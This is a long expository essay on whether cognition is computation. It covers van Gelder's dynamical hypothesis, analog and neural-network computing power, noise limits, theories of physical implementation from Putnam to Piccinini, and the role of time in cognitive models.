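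Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions written as strings of symbols. The string becomes the digits of a number between 0 and 1, and a polynomial formula turns this number and the string's length into the starting state. All the coefficients are rational, meaning fractions of whole numbers. The answer is yes if one particular variable reaches 1 and no if it reaches −1, and the variable must then stay at or beyond that value. The theorem is that such a system can answer a type of question with a curve of polynomial length if and only if a Turing machine can answer it in polynomial time. "Polynomial" means that the length or the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. By this measure, continuous computation is neither much faster nor much slower than classical computation.

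### A Turing machine in a square

A few varying quantities can replace a Turing machine's tape. The physicist Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 that even a particle moving in three dimensions, under suitable forces, can be equivalent to a universal Turing machine. His method stores the whole tape in the digits of two numbers.

*A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (Bournez and Pouly, 2018) describes an encoding that works for the stroke-adding machine. It represents a stroke as 1 and a blank as 0. The scanned cell and those to its right, in order, are the digits of a binary fraction r. The cells to the left, starting with the nearest, are the digits of another fraction, l. With four strokes on the tape and the scanner on the first, r is 0.1111 in binary, or 15/16, and l is 0.

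If r is at least 1/2, the scanner is on a stroke and has to move right, so the system replaces r with 2r − 1 and l with (l + 1)/2. Four moves take the pair (l, r) from (0, 15/16) through (1/2, 7/8), (3/4, 3/4) and (7/8, 1/2) to (15/16, 0). Now r is less than 1/2, so the scanner is on a blank, and the system adds 1/2 to r and halts. In binary, the two fractions now have a total of five 1s, which represent five strokes. A third number can represent the machine's internal state.

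Each move to the right stretches distances in one direction and squeezes them in the other. A universal machine needs more cases than this one but no new kind of operation. Mathematicians have since found universal machines in other systems, including smooth maps of a line segment to itself. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025) reports them in steady flows of a viscous fluid.

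Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever halt. So if a dynamical system contains a universal machine, no algorithm can determine, for every starting point, whether the system will ever reach the region that represents halting. Unlike the unpredictability of chaotic systems, this limit would remain even if we knew the starting point exactly. The system can still be computable in van Gelder's sense, since a computer can work out each of its moves.

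The encoding above changes in steps. To get the same result in continuous time, designers add variables that act as a clock, so that one group of quantities holds still while another changes. Normally the size of the step matters a great deal. For example, if dz/dt = 1 − 2z is followed from z = 0 in steps of 1, z alternates between 0 and 1 forever. In steps of 1/2 it goes straight to 1/2 and stays there, and in continuous time it approaches 1/2 gradually. But in *One Polynomial Field for Every Euler Step and the Flow*, Bournez (2026) proves that for every Turing machine that always halts, there is a single polynomial system that carries out the machine's computation in steps of 1, in smaller or irregular steps, or continuously. Moving from discrete to continuous time therefore doesn't have to change what a system computes.

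Bournez's construction requires extreme precision. It tolerates disturbances no larger than h⁵¹², where h is a scale that has to shrink as the machine uses more tape. Even if h were as large as 1/2, the limit would be less than 10⁻¹⁵⁴. Bournez presents the figures as bounds on resources and doesn't suggest that anyone could build the device.

### Networks with perfect weights

Connectionists were more interested in recurrent neural networks, in which the units' outputs feed back into the network. In *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) studied a version in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the other units' values and the input. Its next value is that sum, or 0 if the sum is negative, or 1 if the sum is greater than 1. They proved that networks with rational weights can do everything Turing machines can, in time proportional to the Turing machine's,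 and that about 1,000 units are enough for a universal machine. Whole-number weights are not enough because, as Bournez and Pouly note, they make the network essentially a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape.

Two years later, in *Analog computation via neural networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) allowed the weights to be any real numbers. Given exponential time, such networks can answer any yes-or-no question, including those that no Turing machine can answer. In polynomial time their power is limited, but still greater than a Turing machine's.

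The additional power comes from the weights, since a real number can have infinitely many digits that no algorithm can generate. Bournez and Pouly describe a number whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth Turing machine halts and 0 if it doesn't. A network that had this number as a weight and could read any of its digits would solve the halting problem, but only because the weight already contained the answers. Nobody could calculate the weight, and reading its hundredth digit would require a precision of about one part in 10³⁰.

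Van Gelder cited results like these as proof that some dynamical systems are more powerful than Turing machines. He added that, as far as he knew, no dynamicist in cognitive science had tried to use the extra power.

### How common is universality?

The theorems show that some dynamical systems are universal computers, but not that a typical one is. Rojas and Yampolsky study whether this is typical for the logistic map, a standard example in chaos theory. The map repeatedly replaces x with ax(1 − x), where a is a fixed number between 0 and 4. They start at x = 0.5 and, after each step, record a 1 if the new value is at least 0.5 and a 0 otherwise. They encode a yes-or-no question as a string of 0s and 1s, and the answer is yes if that string ever appears in the record.

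When a = 3.5, x takes the values 0.875, 0.383, 0.827 and 0.501, then repeats them almost exactly. The record is 1011 over and over, so it contains the string 0111 but never 00. It is easy to tell whether a given string will ever appear without running the system for long.

Rojas and Yampolsky prove that for a certain value of a, under a fixed and simple encoding, the map is as powerful as a universal Turing machine. But for almost every value of a, an ordinary algorithm with access to a can answer all such questions in polynomial time. "Almost every" means that a value chosen at random has zero probability of being an exception. Because the algorithm has access to a, answers hidden in a's digits don't count towards the map's computing power. The map is chaotic at every value of a that makes it universal.

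This result covers one family of maps, and evolution and learning don't set a brain's parameters at random. Still, it shows that even if brains are dynamical systems and some dynamical systems are universal computers, it doesn't follow that brains have anything like that power.

### Counting with one number

Several of these results depend on distinguishing numbers that are extremely close together. The psychologists Frank van der Velde and Marc de Kamps objected to van Gelder's hypothesis for this reason, using a much simpler system that Jordan Pollack had published in 1991.

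The system must recognise strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. No finite automaton can do this for strings of every length. If it has 100 states, two of the strings made up of 1 to 101 a's must leave it in the same state. It will then treat them alike whatever comes next, although they need different numbers of b's. The classical solution is to give the machine a stack, a memory where it adds a symbol for each a and removes one for each b.

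Pollack's recogniser stores a single number, which starts at 1. It halves the number for each a, doubles it for each b, and accepts the string if the number ends at 1. For aabb the values are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. For aab the last value is 0.5, so it rejects the string. It would also accept abab, so it needs a separate check that no a comes after a b, which a finite automaton can do. In principle the recogniser can count any number of a's without a stack.

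A physical version couldn't do this. Suppose it can't distinguish values less than 0.001 apart. After eight a's the number is about 0.0039 and after nine it is about 0.0020, so the recogniser can tell these counts apart. After ten it is about 0.0010, which is slightly less than 0.001 below the value for nine, so the recogniser can't tell nine from ten. The doublings also magnify errors. If the number is off by 0.001 after ten a's, it will be off by about 1 after ten b's. Making the resolution a thousand times finer would raise the limit by only ten a's.

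Van der Velde and de Kamps pointed out that Turing had foreseen the problem. He gave his machines a finite number of states because, with infinitely many, some would be too close together to distinguish. They also thought that citing successful simulations on digital computers begged the question, since these computers can keep ten or twenty accurate digits only because they are digital. In their view, cognitive agents are dynamical systems that implement discrete computation. They had built a network whose attractors served as the symbols and rules of a stack machine, and it could produce the same strings of a's and b's.

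### What noise takes away

Results on noisy networks support part of this objection. Mike Casey in 1996, and Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen in 1998, proved that noise reduces the power of analog networks to that of finite automata, and Maass and Orponen showed that an arbitrarily small amount is enough. The theorems apply to networks with bounded values that must answer correctly with a fixed degree of reliability. The recogniser shows roughly why. If values must be 0.001 apart, only about a thousand fit between 0 and 1, and a system that can reliably use only a thousand states is no more powerful than an automaton with a thousand states.

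Some kinds of noise limit computation even more. Bournez and Pouly report a proof that networks with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise can't do everything finite automata can. For example, they can't reliably tell whether an arbitrarily long string began with a 0. Gaussian noise can occasionally push the network's state far from where it was, so the network eventually loses any record of how the string began.

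Noise limits computation less if it shrinks as the problem grows. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, considers whether a system that starts at one point will ever reach another. In general no algorithm can decide this, because the question includes the halting problem. An algorithm can decide it for robust systems, where sufficiently small disturbances wouldn't change the answer. If the disturbances a system can withstand don't shrink too fast as the questions get longer, the reachability problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems a Turing machine can solve with a polynomial amount of tape. Blanc proves that, under some further conditions, the reachability problem is as hard as any in that class. Robust systems can therefore still compute a great deal, as long as their precision can increase with the size of the task.

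The theorems about fixed noise are less damaging to dynamicists than they sound, because a real digital computer has finite memory and is therefore a finite automaton too. In practice, the two kinds of machine differ in how they gain states. A computer with ten binary memory cells has 1,024 states, about as many as one analog quantity with a resolution of one part in a thousand. Adding an eleventh cell, no more precise than the others, doubles the computer's states, whereas the analog quantity has to become twice as precise. An analog system can also add more quantities, and a brain has billions of neurons. But Casey proved that a network that reliably does a finite automaton's job must organise its state space to mirror the automaton's states, which suggests that adding quantities leads back towards discreteness.

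Van Gelder replied that van der Velde and de Kamps had shown that analog computation has limits, but not that it is too unreliable for human cognition. He said reliability depends on the task and the system, and noted that astronomers still used analog computers for some demanding calculations. He added that people are unreliable too, and that analog models might explain their failures better than digital ones. His example was the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman's work on networks that process language. According to Elman, the networks' limitations and errors resemble those of human subjects.

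Sentences that nest one clause inside another have the same pattern as Pollack's strings, with a series of nouns followed by an equal number of verbs. Most people understand "The rat that the cat bit squealed", but get lost in "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit squealed", which has only three of each. A recogniser that failed so early would have a resolution of about 0.1, not 0.001. A classical theorist can explain the same failure by giving the stack room for only two or three items. So the human limit answers the objection but doesn't favour analog models over classical ones. The pattern of errors might favour them, since a recogniser that keeps count with an imprecise number should confuse neighbouring counts more often than distant ones. Even then, a classical theorist could propose a stack that occasionally loses an item.

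### What van Gelder conceded

Van Gelder accepted that there is "no inherent conflict between dynamics and computation". He used "computing" for any process that systematically turns questions into answers. The square-root equation does this without being a digital computer, so his 1998 hypothesis could oppose only digital computation.

He used this distinction to answer an argument from language. Linguists classify grammars by how powerful a machine must be to handle them. According to the argument, human languages need at least a linear-bounded automaton, which is a Turing machine whose tape is no longer than a fixed multiple of its input, so speakers must be computers at least that powerful. Van Gelder agreed, but said this showed only how powerful speakers are, not which kind of computer they are. The theorems support him, since polynomial differential equations and networks with rational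 weights have the required power in principle. Noise would prevent a real network of fixed size from handling sentences of every length, but real speakers can't do so either, because their memory is limited.

Computing power therefore can't settle the dispute. Classical theorists can't argue that continuous systems are too weak in principle for language or arithmetic, and dynamicists have no evidence that human thinking goes beyond what a Turing machine can do. The proofs also support the dynamicists' position less than they might seem to, because many of the proofs construct a dynamical system that implements a Turing machine. By van Gelder's own reasoning about the Macintosh, such a system is a digital computer at the level that matters. Pollack's recogniser is a better example for van Gelder's purposes, since it counts by changing a quantity and has no stack of symbols.

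Chrisley didn't dispute this narrower claim, but he complained that van Gelder had given his target the wrong name. Van Gelder called it "the computational hypothesis", but he opposed a specific form of digital computation. Chrisley added that van Gelder wasn't rejecting effective procedures either, because a process can depend on quantities and still be effective. In the original article, van Gelder had defended the name by saying that he was following the standard philosophical account, and that many models in cognitive science fit it. But the name is misleading, because someone who hears that dynamicists reject the computational hypothesis will naturally suppose that they think the mind doesn't compute. Van Gelder's 1998 hypothesis would be true even of a mind that worked entirely like Shannon's analog computer.

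## What makes a physical process a computation?

Turing's definitions apply to abstract machines, so to decide whether a physical object such as a laptop, governor or brain computes, we need a rule for pairing its physical states with the states of an abstract machine. The most permissive rule accepts any pairing under which the object's states follow one another in the order the machine's table requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces this rule to 1960s papers by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. By 1988 Putnam had turned against computational theories of mind and argued that ordinary objects implement automata too easily for such theories to be informative.

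### Putnam's rock

Putnam argued that an ordinary object, such as a rock, can be described as running any finite automaton that takes no input. For example, the automaton might alternate between two states, A and B, and the rock might lie on the ground from 12:00 to 12:07. Putnam assumed that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps altering it. We can therefore label all the rock's physical states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and all the others "B", so that the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. For other automata, only the labels have to change. Searle argued similarly that, under the right interpretation, his wall runs the WordStar word processor.

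If Putnam and Searle are right that a rock runs the same automata as a brain, computationalism is true but uninformative. Dynamicists who deny that the brain is a computer would be wrong, because everything would be a computer.

### Chalmers's causal account

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam matched only the record of a single run. An automaton's table also determines what would happen in other circumstances. If a cloud had cooled the rock at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that has no label. If the table has a line leading from state C to state D, but the run never reaches C, nothing in the rock corresponds to that line. Chalmers therefore requires that, for every line of the table, a physical state that matches the first formal state must reliably cause one that matches the second, however the object got there.

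He then shows that this requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the successive clock readings stand for the automaton's run from one starting state. At 2, they stand for a run from a state the first run missed, and so on until every state has a match. Every transition then has a reliable physical counterpart, so any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input.

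Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind, but adding input doesn't fully solve the problem. He imagines two automata that output zero whatever they receive. One does nothing else, while the other first works out whether its input is a prime number. If we give the first a dial and a record of all its past inputs, it counts as implementing the second, even though it never checks whether a number is prime.

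Chalmers's solution is to give the states parts. In a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of components, as in the stroke-adding machine. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the table specifies how each depends on the others. A physical copy must respond correctly to every combination of components, including those that never occur. If there are 1,000 components with ten possible values each, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would meet this requirement at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

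One kind of false implementation still qualifies. If every component stores a copy of the system's entire previous state, we can again label the states however we like. A system with three components would triple in size at each step, growing about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps. No such system could exist for long, but Chalmers thinks it shouldn't count even in principle, and he left it to others to find a condition that excludes it.

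Some critics object to relying on events that never happen. *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop's rejoinder to Chalmers, makes this objection, and the philosopher Tim Maudlin had already raised a related puzzle about consciousness. It seems strange that a machine's experience during a run should change if we disable a part that is idle throughout that run. This puzzle is serious for theories of consciousness but has less force against an account of computation, because a calculator that displays 56 whatever someone enters isn't multiplying, even when they enter 7 × 8.

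### No computation without representation

Chalmers's account doesn't mention what a system's states mean. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that there is "no computation without representation", and a simple device gives one reason to agree with him. It has two input wires and one output wire, each carrying a low, medium or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count only a high voltage as 1, the output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so the device computes "and". If we also count a medium voltage as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is, so the device computes "or". Both ways of pairing voltages with digits meet the causal condition for the same device at the same time.

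Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, defends a semantic account, on which what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. For example, a device can compute "or" when it is part of a burglar alarm in which medium and high voltages both stand for an open window. Elsewhere, Shagrir argues that the laws of nature allow a single system to implement several complex automata at once, and that existing theories of implementation don't exclude this. If implementing the right automaton were enough for having a mind, such a system might have several minds. Chalmers accepts that a computer running two intelligent programs would have two minds, but this is easier to believe when the programs use different parts of the machine.

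A semantic theorist has to say which representations count. Fodor requires them to have a grammar, as sentences do. A model such as decision field theory would then not be computational, because a level of preference has no grammatical parts. It could be computational on more liberal versions, but if any handling of representations is computation, then so is painting a portrait or recording a speech. Frances Egan, in work published between 1999 and 2025, takes the relevant contents to be mathematical. On her view, a turning shaft in a differential analyser could stand for a number whether the operator was studying a bridge or a comet.

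The main objection is that meaning plays no part in the mathematical theory of computation. As Chalmers points out, a Turing machine whose table was filled in at random would still be a Turing machine, even if it had no sensible interpretation. Chrisley gives the practical example of the roboticist Rodney Brooks's mobile robots, which were meant to work without representations but had controllers that were the same kind of system as digital computers. Someone who accepts Fodor's slogan has to say either that Brooks was wrong about his robots or that their controllers didn't compute.

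### Mechanisms that have the function of computing

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defines computation without appealing to meaning. On his mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions, as the parts of a heart do, and one of the mechanism's functions is to process vehicles according to a rule. A vehicle is a variable or signal, such as a voltage or a row of digits, and the rule must depend on differences between portions of it. The rule must also be medium-independent, so a mechanism made of different materials could follow it. Digital computers process strings of discrete states by rules that depend on where each state comes in the string. Analog computers process variables that can be continuous, using operations such as integration.

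On Piccinini's account, a rock doesn't compute because its parts have no functions. A stomach has a function, but it doesn't compute either, because breaking down food requires particular chemicals. The account also explains how a computation can go wrong. If a faulty calculator gives 54 for 7 × 8, Chalmers's account implies only that it has implemented some other computation. On Piccinini's account, the calculator's function is to multiply and it has failed to do so, which is also how its owner would describe the fault.

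Whether a physical process counts as a computation depends largely on medium independence, which Williams identifies as one of the features that make the account wholly mechanistic. Critics have argued that a loose reading admits too many systems, while a strict one excludes the brain. The governor shows how this could happen. It seems to compute if its function is to convert a speed into a valve setting by a rule, since an electronic controller could follow the same rule. But if its function is to let the right amount of steam into an engine, only something that controls steam can perform it. We can describe a brain either way too, since neurons transform signals but also have to move muscles.

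### Are nerve signals digital, analog or neither?

Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar argue that brains compute, but that neural computation in general is neither digital nor analog. The Brains Blog's *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2011) summarizes their argument. Signals such as firing rates are graded, like continuous quantities, but they consist of separate spikes. A cell can't fire two and a half times, so the signal isn't continuous. It also isn't a string of digits, because order matters in such a string: 10110 and 01101 are different even though each contains three 1s. If a neuron responds only to how often another cell fires, three spikes in a given period have the same effect in either arrangement. The timing of spikes can matter too, but timings differ by an amount rather than by position in a numbered sequence.

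Piccinini and Bahar conclude that neural computation is *sui generis*, a distinct kind of computation that needs its own mathematical theory. According to The Brains Blog's *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), the rules of neural computation depend on features such as the frequency and timing of signals, which different physical systems could share. Wajnerman Paz (2013) accepts for the sake of argument that brains compute in this way, but replies that another kind of computing system could still realise the same processing.

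Maley (2018) argues that brains may well be analog computers. He defines analog computation as the manipulation of analog representations, in which a physical quantity increases or decreases along with the quantity it represents. The representation doesn't have to be continuous. The sand at the bottom of an hourglass represents elapsed time in this way, even though it arrives one grain at a time. A cell that fires faster in brighter light would be analog in the same sense. Maley and Piccinini therefore disagree partly about whether "analog" implies "continuous". Neither thinks the brain is a digital computer in general, which agrees with the negative half of van Gelder's 1998 hypothesis.

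### Four test cases

The accounts differ on which of these systems compute: a laptop, a differential analyser, Watt's governor and a recurrent neural network. The network in the table has its own circuits, because a network run as a program on a laptop would be part of the laptop's computation.

| System | Any mapping | Causal account (Chalmers) | Semantic account (Fodor, Shagrir) | Mechanistic account (Piccinini) |
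|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Computes | Computes | Computes, if its states represent | Computes digitally |
| Differential analyser | Computes | Computes | Computes, unless representations need a grammar | Computes in analog form |
| Watt's governor | Computes | Computes something simple | Computes only if the arms' angle represents the speed, and representations need no grammar | Doubtful: depends on how we describe its function |
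| Recurrent neural network | Computes | Computes | Computes, unless representations need a grammar | Computes, if processing signals is its function |

Chalmers's definition needs some adjustment to cover the differential analyser, because his automata have discrete states and steps. He suggests replacing these with continuous quantities and differential equations, and considers it largely a matter of terminology whether the result is still computation. He also argues that a discrete description would be good enough for a brain, because background noise swamps any effect of a difference in the tenth decimal place.

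The governor and the differential analyser are both metal machines whose moving parts obey differential equations. The semantic and mechanistic accounts can distinguish them because people built the analyser to solve equations and read the answers from it. If a physics teacher spun a governor by hand and read the angle of its arms to solve the equation for a rotating pendulum, it would compute on both accounts, even though the metal would behave just as it does in the factory. To tell whether something computes on these accounts, we have to know what it is for or what its states stand for, as well as its equations.

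Neural networks are the hardest case to classify because they are plainly dynamical systems as well. One example is a single unit that feeds back into itself. Its next value is 2x − 0.5 + 2u, where x is its current value and u is an input of 1, −1 or 0. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. With no input, a starting value of 0.6 becomes 0.7, then 0.9, then 1, where it stays, while any value below 0.5 falls to 0. An input of 1 sends the unit to 1 at once, and an input of −1 sends it to 0. So the unit has two attractors, 0 and 1, and it stores the last nonzero input it received.

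We can label values above 0.5 "on" and values below 0.5 "off". This mapping passes a stricter test, which Piccinini and Neal Anderson proposed in their 2024 book on physical computation. The test requires each physical state to carry exactly as much information about the rest of the computation as the abstract state it stands for. Kersten (2026) calls this the book's most important criterion in a review titled *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*. The rock fails because its exact condition reveals which of the seven stages it has reached, and the label "A" doesn't. The unit passes because knowing that its value is 0.6 is no more useful for predicting its later "ons" and "offs" than knowing only that it is on.

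The choice equation also has two attractors, but it fails the test if we label its states "left" and "right". A person with a leaning of 0.1 and one with a leaning of 1 are both labelled "right". If the evidence then shifts slightly leftwards, to h = −0.2, the first ends up on the left and the second stays on the right, so the label omits a difference that affects the outcome. The unit avoids this problem because its inputs are always strong enough to determine which state it ends up in, which is also how engineers design computer memory. Whether a system with attractors is digital therefore depends partly on its inputs. In a larger network, according to Chalmers, the representations are usually patterns across many units, and individual units may represent nothing. He counts this as computation, but not as computation on symbols.

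### Can we map anything onto an equation?

Chrisley thought that Putnam's argument would also apply to dynamical systems, so that every object would implement every equation. He had argued in 1994 that digital computation escapes this problem because its discrete states and causal transitions limit what can implement it. He knew of no similar solution for dynamical systems, and doubted that anyone could find one without dropping the requirement that such systems be quantitative.

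A warming rock illustrates his worry. Suppose its temperature rises steadily from 10 to 20 degrees over three hours. Under the choice equation with even evidence, a leaning takes about three units of time to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. If we label each temperature with the leaning the equation gives for that moment, so that 15 degrees is labeled 0.41, the rock follows the equation perfectly.

Van Gelder replied that this was a general problem in metaphysics, not a special difficulty for his hypothesis, and that scientists judge which correspondences are reasonable. They accept that planets obey Newton's laws, but wouldn't take seriously a contrived mapping under which planets obeyed the Hodgkin–Huxley equation for nerve cells. This is a fair description of scientific practice, but it doesn't explain what makes one mapping reasonable and another contrived.

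Chalmers's requirement of reliability wouldn't be enough here. His clock and dial can imitate the choice equation too, if the dial stands for the starting lean and we label each clock reading with the leaning the equation gives after that much time. The imitation works from every starting point, but it fails if the evidence changes partway through, because the change doesn't affect the clock. It also doesn't meet van Gelder's amended definition, which requires a measure of distance that doesn't come from the system's behaviour. Measured with an ordinary thermometer, the rock warms at a constant rate, while the leaning speeds up and then slows down.

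So there is a remedy that still uses quantities, but it needs an independent scale. As Eliasmith pointed out, researchers don't have one for quantities such as valence in decision field theory.

### Do broad definitions make computationalism trivial?

Chrisley distinguished two readings of "cognition is computation". On the opaque reading, computation is whatever our current theory of computation describes, and that theory is the best way to understand cognition. On the transparent reading, computation is whatever computers and similar systems turn out to be doing, and the best theory of that will also be the best theory of cognition. Chrisley doubted that formal theories capture how real computers work. If he is right, van Gelder's arguments against formal digital computation don't affect the transparent reading.

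Van Gelder answered that his critics had offered no worked-out alternative to the formal definition. That reply was reasonable in 1998 but is now out of date. In The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation*, Piccinini recalls that when he was a graduate student in the 1990s, the mainstream view was that computation proper is digital. He now thinks the debate should be about which kind of computation the brain performs. The broader use of "computation" isn't a recent invention to protect computationalism. *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*, also on The Brains Blog, notes that Turing was familiar with differential analysers, which people later called analog computers.

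On the transparent reading, however, no discovery about brains will count against the computationalist's claim if a future theory of computation can include whatever brains turn out to do. To make the claim testable, a computationalist has to commit to a definition of computation first and then find out whether brains fit it.

Some definitions of computation are so broad that every physical process counts as one. Dodig Crnkovic and Giovagnoli (2012), in *Computing Nature*, defend the view that the whole universe computes its next state from its current one. They compare this to the theory that all matter consists of atoms, which doesn't imply that all objects are alike. The comparison defends their view well as physics, but it doesn't support computationalism about the mind. We would learn nothing about thinking from being told that brains compute in this sense, just as we learn nothing about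 it from being told that they consist of atoms.

Chalmers also allows that every physical system computes something, but he makes the stronger claim that the right computation is enough for a mind. He lists discoveries that would refute this claim, such as uncomputable laws of physics that affect thinking, or mental abilities that depend on infinitely precise quantities. So the claim isn't trivial, but evidence for decision field theory or any other ordinary dynamical model wouldn't count against it.

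Piccinini's definition covers digital, analog and neural computation but excludes rocks and stomachs, so dynamicists have a specific claim to dispute. They could argue that neurons don't have the function of processing signals by medium-independent rules, or that explanations of thinking don't need to mention that function. Piccinini and Neal Anderson argue that neural computation, together with an account of biological function, can explain cognition, though they think consciousness probably requires more. Kersten admires the book but points out that it concentrates on computer science and engineering, with little on how its account fits the way neuroscientists build and use models.

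Even if Piccinini is right, van Gelder's 1998 hypothesis could still be true, since it conflicts only with the view that cognition is digital computation. But it also requires that the explanation of each kind of cognitive performance be dynamical at the highest relevant level. We can't determine from a theory of how neurons signal what that level is for choosing or problem solving, or whether the best explanation at that level is dynamical.

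## Does a computational account leave out time?

Van Gelder expected dynamical explanations to succeed mainly because people think in real time. Thinking takes time, a spoken sentence exists only as a change over time, and someone dealing with moving objects or other people often fails if the timing is wrong. He thought classical theorists were betting that they could ignore most of this and describe cognition as a sequence of states.

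The argument from time rests on two premises, that timing is essential to cognition and that an algorithm specifies only the order of its steps. As Hutson (2021) puts it in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, labelling the steps in order doesn't show how long any of them takes. The stroke-adding machine, for example, gives the right answer whether its scanner takes a microsecond or a century to move one cell. If both premises are true, an algorithm can't be a complete account of cognition.

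A dynamicist might conclude only that classical models rarely predict how long people take, which modellers could fix. Computationalism itself is threatened only by the stronger conclusion that such models can't account for timing at all, because timing isn't part of an algorithm.

### In time and over time

The roboticist Tim Smithers supported the bolder conclusion by distinguishing processes that happen in time from those that merely happen over time. Van Gelder illustrated the distinction with jazz improvisation, which happens in time, and the accumulation of points on a driving licence, which happens over time. A musician who plays the right notes in the right order but at the wrong moments is playing badly. A driver who gets three points for each of two offences has six points, whether the offences were a day or a month apart.

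Smithers counted a robot's movements among the processes that depend on their speed. A robot that makes the right table-tennis stroke at half the speed misses the ball. Computation takes time too, but it remains the same computation at any speed. An engineer can require a program to finish within a hundredth of a second, but Smithers regarded this as an extra constraint on the implementation, not as part of what the program computes. He complained that roboticists had hidden the difficulty from themselves by assuming that faster computers would eventually let a robot's symbolic reasoning keep up with its surroundings.

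In many places, points on a driving licence expire after a few years, so an official who works out a driver's total needs the dates of the offences. The total depends on how much time has passed since each offence, but not on how fast the official does the subtraction. A computation can therefore use durations as data even though its own speed doesn't matter.

The psychologist Benny Shanon argued that some mental acts are inherently temporal. To judge how smooth a piece of silk is, for example, a person has to run a hand along it. Shanon considered this a single act extended in time, not a series of readings that the mind collects and adds up. By contrast, he thought the time a computational operation takes was a mere technicality. He was right that we can get some information only by moving, but a program can also take input from a moving sensor, so the example doesn't show whether the brain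 processes that information by computing.

### Response times

In *The Place of Time in Cognition*, Weiskopf (2004) accepts that many classical models don't predict timing. A model of categorization may predict which category people put an object in but not how long they take to decide, and sometimes the experimenters didn't record the times either.

Chater and Hahn denied that this was a general failing. Complexity theory, a central part of computer science, studies how the number of steps an algorithm needs grows with the size of the problem. If every move takes equally long, the 255-move Tower of Hanoi takes about 36 times as long as the 7-move one. Chater and Hahn also cited psychological models that deal with timing directly. Anderson and Matessa used if-then rules to model how long people take to recall items from a list, and Keane and colleagues compared theories of analogy by their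 predictions about response times.

Classical models can predict timing, and some do. But complexity theory counts steps, and we can convert a number of steps into a response time only if we know how long the steps take. Shanon made the same complaint about reaction-time experiments. The theories behind those experiments would allow the mental operations to be faster or slower than they are.

Weiskopf's remedy is to add to the algorithm assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each basic operation. Suppose that, in the three-disc Tower of Hanoi, setting a goal takes two seconds and moving a disc takes one. The first move needs three new goals, so it should take 7 seconds, and the fifth needs two, so it should take 5. The third and seventh moves need one new goal each, so they should take 3 seconds each, and the other three moves should take 1 second each. The whole solution should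 take 21 seconds.

Dynamicists object that modellers can choose these durations to fit whatever they observe. Weiskopf replies that other evidence can restrict the choice. If people take only half a second to set each goal in a different task, that is evidence against the two-second estimate. Knowledge of the brain can also restrict the choice because, as Newell pointed out, the speed of neurons limits how many operations can fit into a simple action. If an elementary neural operation takes 5 milliseconds, for instance, no more than 100 can follow one another in half a second.

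Dynamical models also need a source for their durations. In decision field theory, the parameter h is the time a person takes to compare one pair of expected outcomes before turning to the next. Weiskopf notes that Busemeyer and Townsend set it by fitting the model to behavioural data, just as a classical modeller would.

The choice equation has the same gap, because it doesn't specify how long a unit of time lasts. A near-tie takes 5.3 units to resolve and a clearer preference takes 3.0. If a unit lasts 200 milliseconds, the two decisions take about 1.06 and 0.60 seconds, and if it lasts 100, they take half as long. The equation predicts the ratio of the two times, but the scale has to be estimated from data. The equation's advantage is that a single scale fixes the timing of the whole process, whereas an algorithm with ten kinds of operation may need ten separate durations.

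### Is there a new mental state at every instant?

Adding durations still doesn't give an algorithm any states between its steps. Van Gelder and Port argued in 1995 that a cognitive system has a state at every point in time, because cognitive processes are physical processes in biological hardware. A classical theorist could agree, on the view that each state lasts until the next begins, so Weiskopf takes van Gelder and Port to mean that the system is in a different cognitive state at practically every instant.

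He objects that this doesn't follow from the physics. In a fraction of a second, neurotransmitters drift a little further across a synapse and muscle fibres contract imperceptibly, but the person may still be thinking the same thing. Many physical states can correspond to one cognitive state, just as many voltages count as the same 1 in a computer's memory. Cognition might still be continuous, but dynamicists need evidence for that, and the continuity of time doesn't provide it.

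Van Gelder and Port cite as evidence activities such as tennis, which seem to require internal states that vary as finely as the surroundings do. Weiskopf answers that a player needs to distinguish the ball's positions only well enough to hit it, and that much of cognition consists of discarding detail. He adds that nerve cells send all-or-nothing signals, which suit a noisy channel better than finely graded ones would. This point is weaker, because the timing of those signals can still vary continuously.

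### A program with a deadline

When a computationalist adds durations to an algorithm, does that answer the argument from time or concede it? A program that controls an engine is a good test. Suppose the program reads the engine's speed at regular intervals and compares it with the desired speed. If the engine is running 10 turns a minute too fast, the program makes it lose speed at a rate of 20 turns a minute every second until the next reading. In general, the rate of correction is twice the error. If e is the error at one reading and T is the number of seconds between readings, the error at the next reading is

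e − 2eT = (1 − 2T)e

When T = 0.1, each cycle leaves 80% of the error, and after a second about 11% remains. When T = 1, an error of 10 becomes −10, then 10 again, and the engine never settles. When T = 1.5, the engine still alternates between too fast and too slow, but the error doubles each cycle. The program follows the same instructions in the same order in all three cases, but it controls the engine only in the first.

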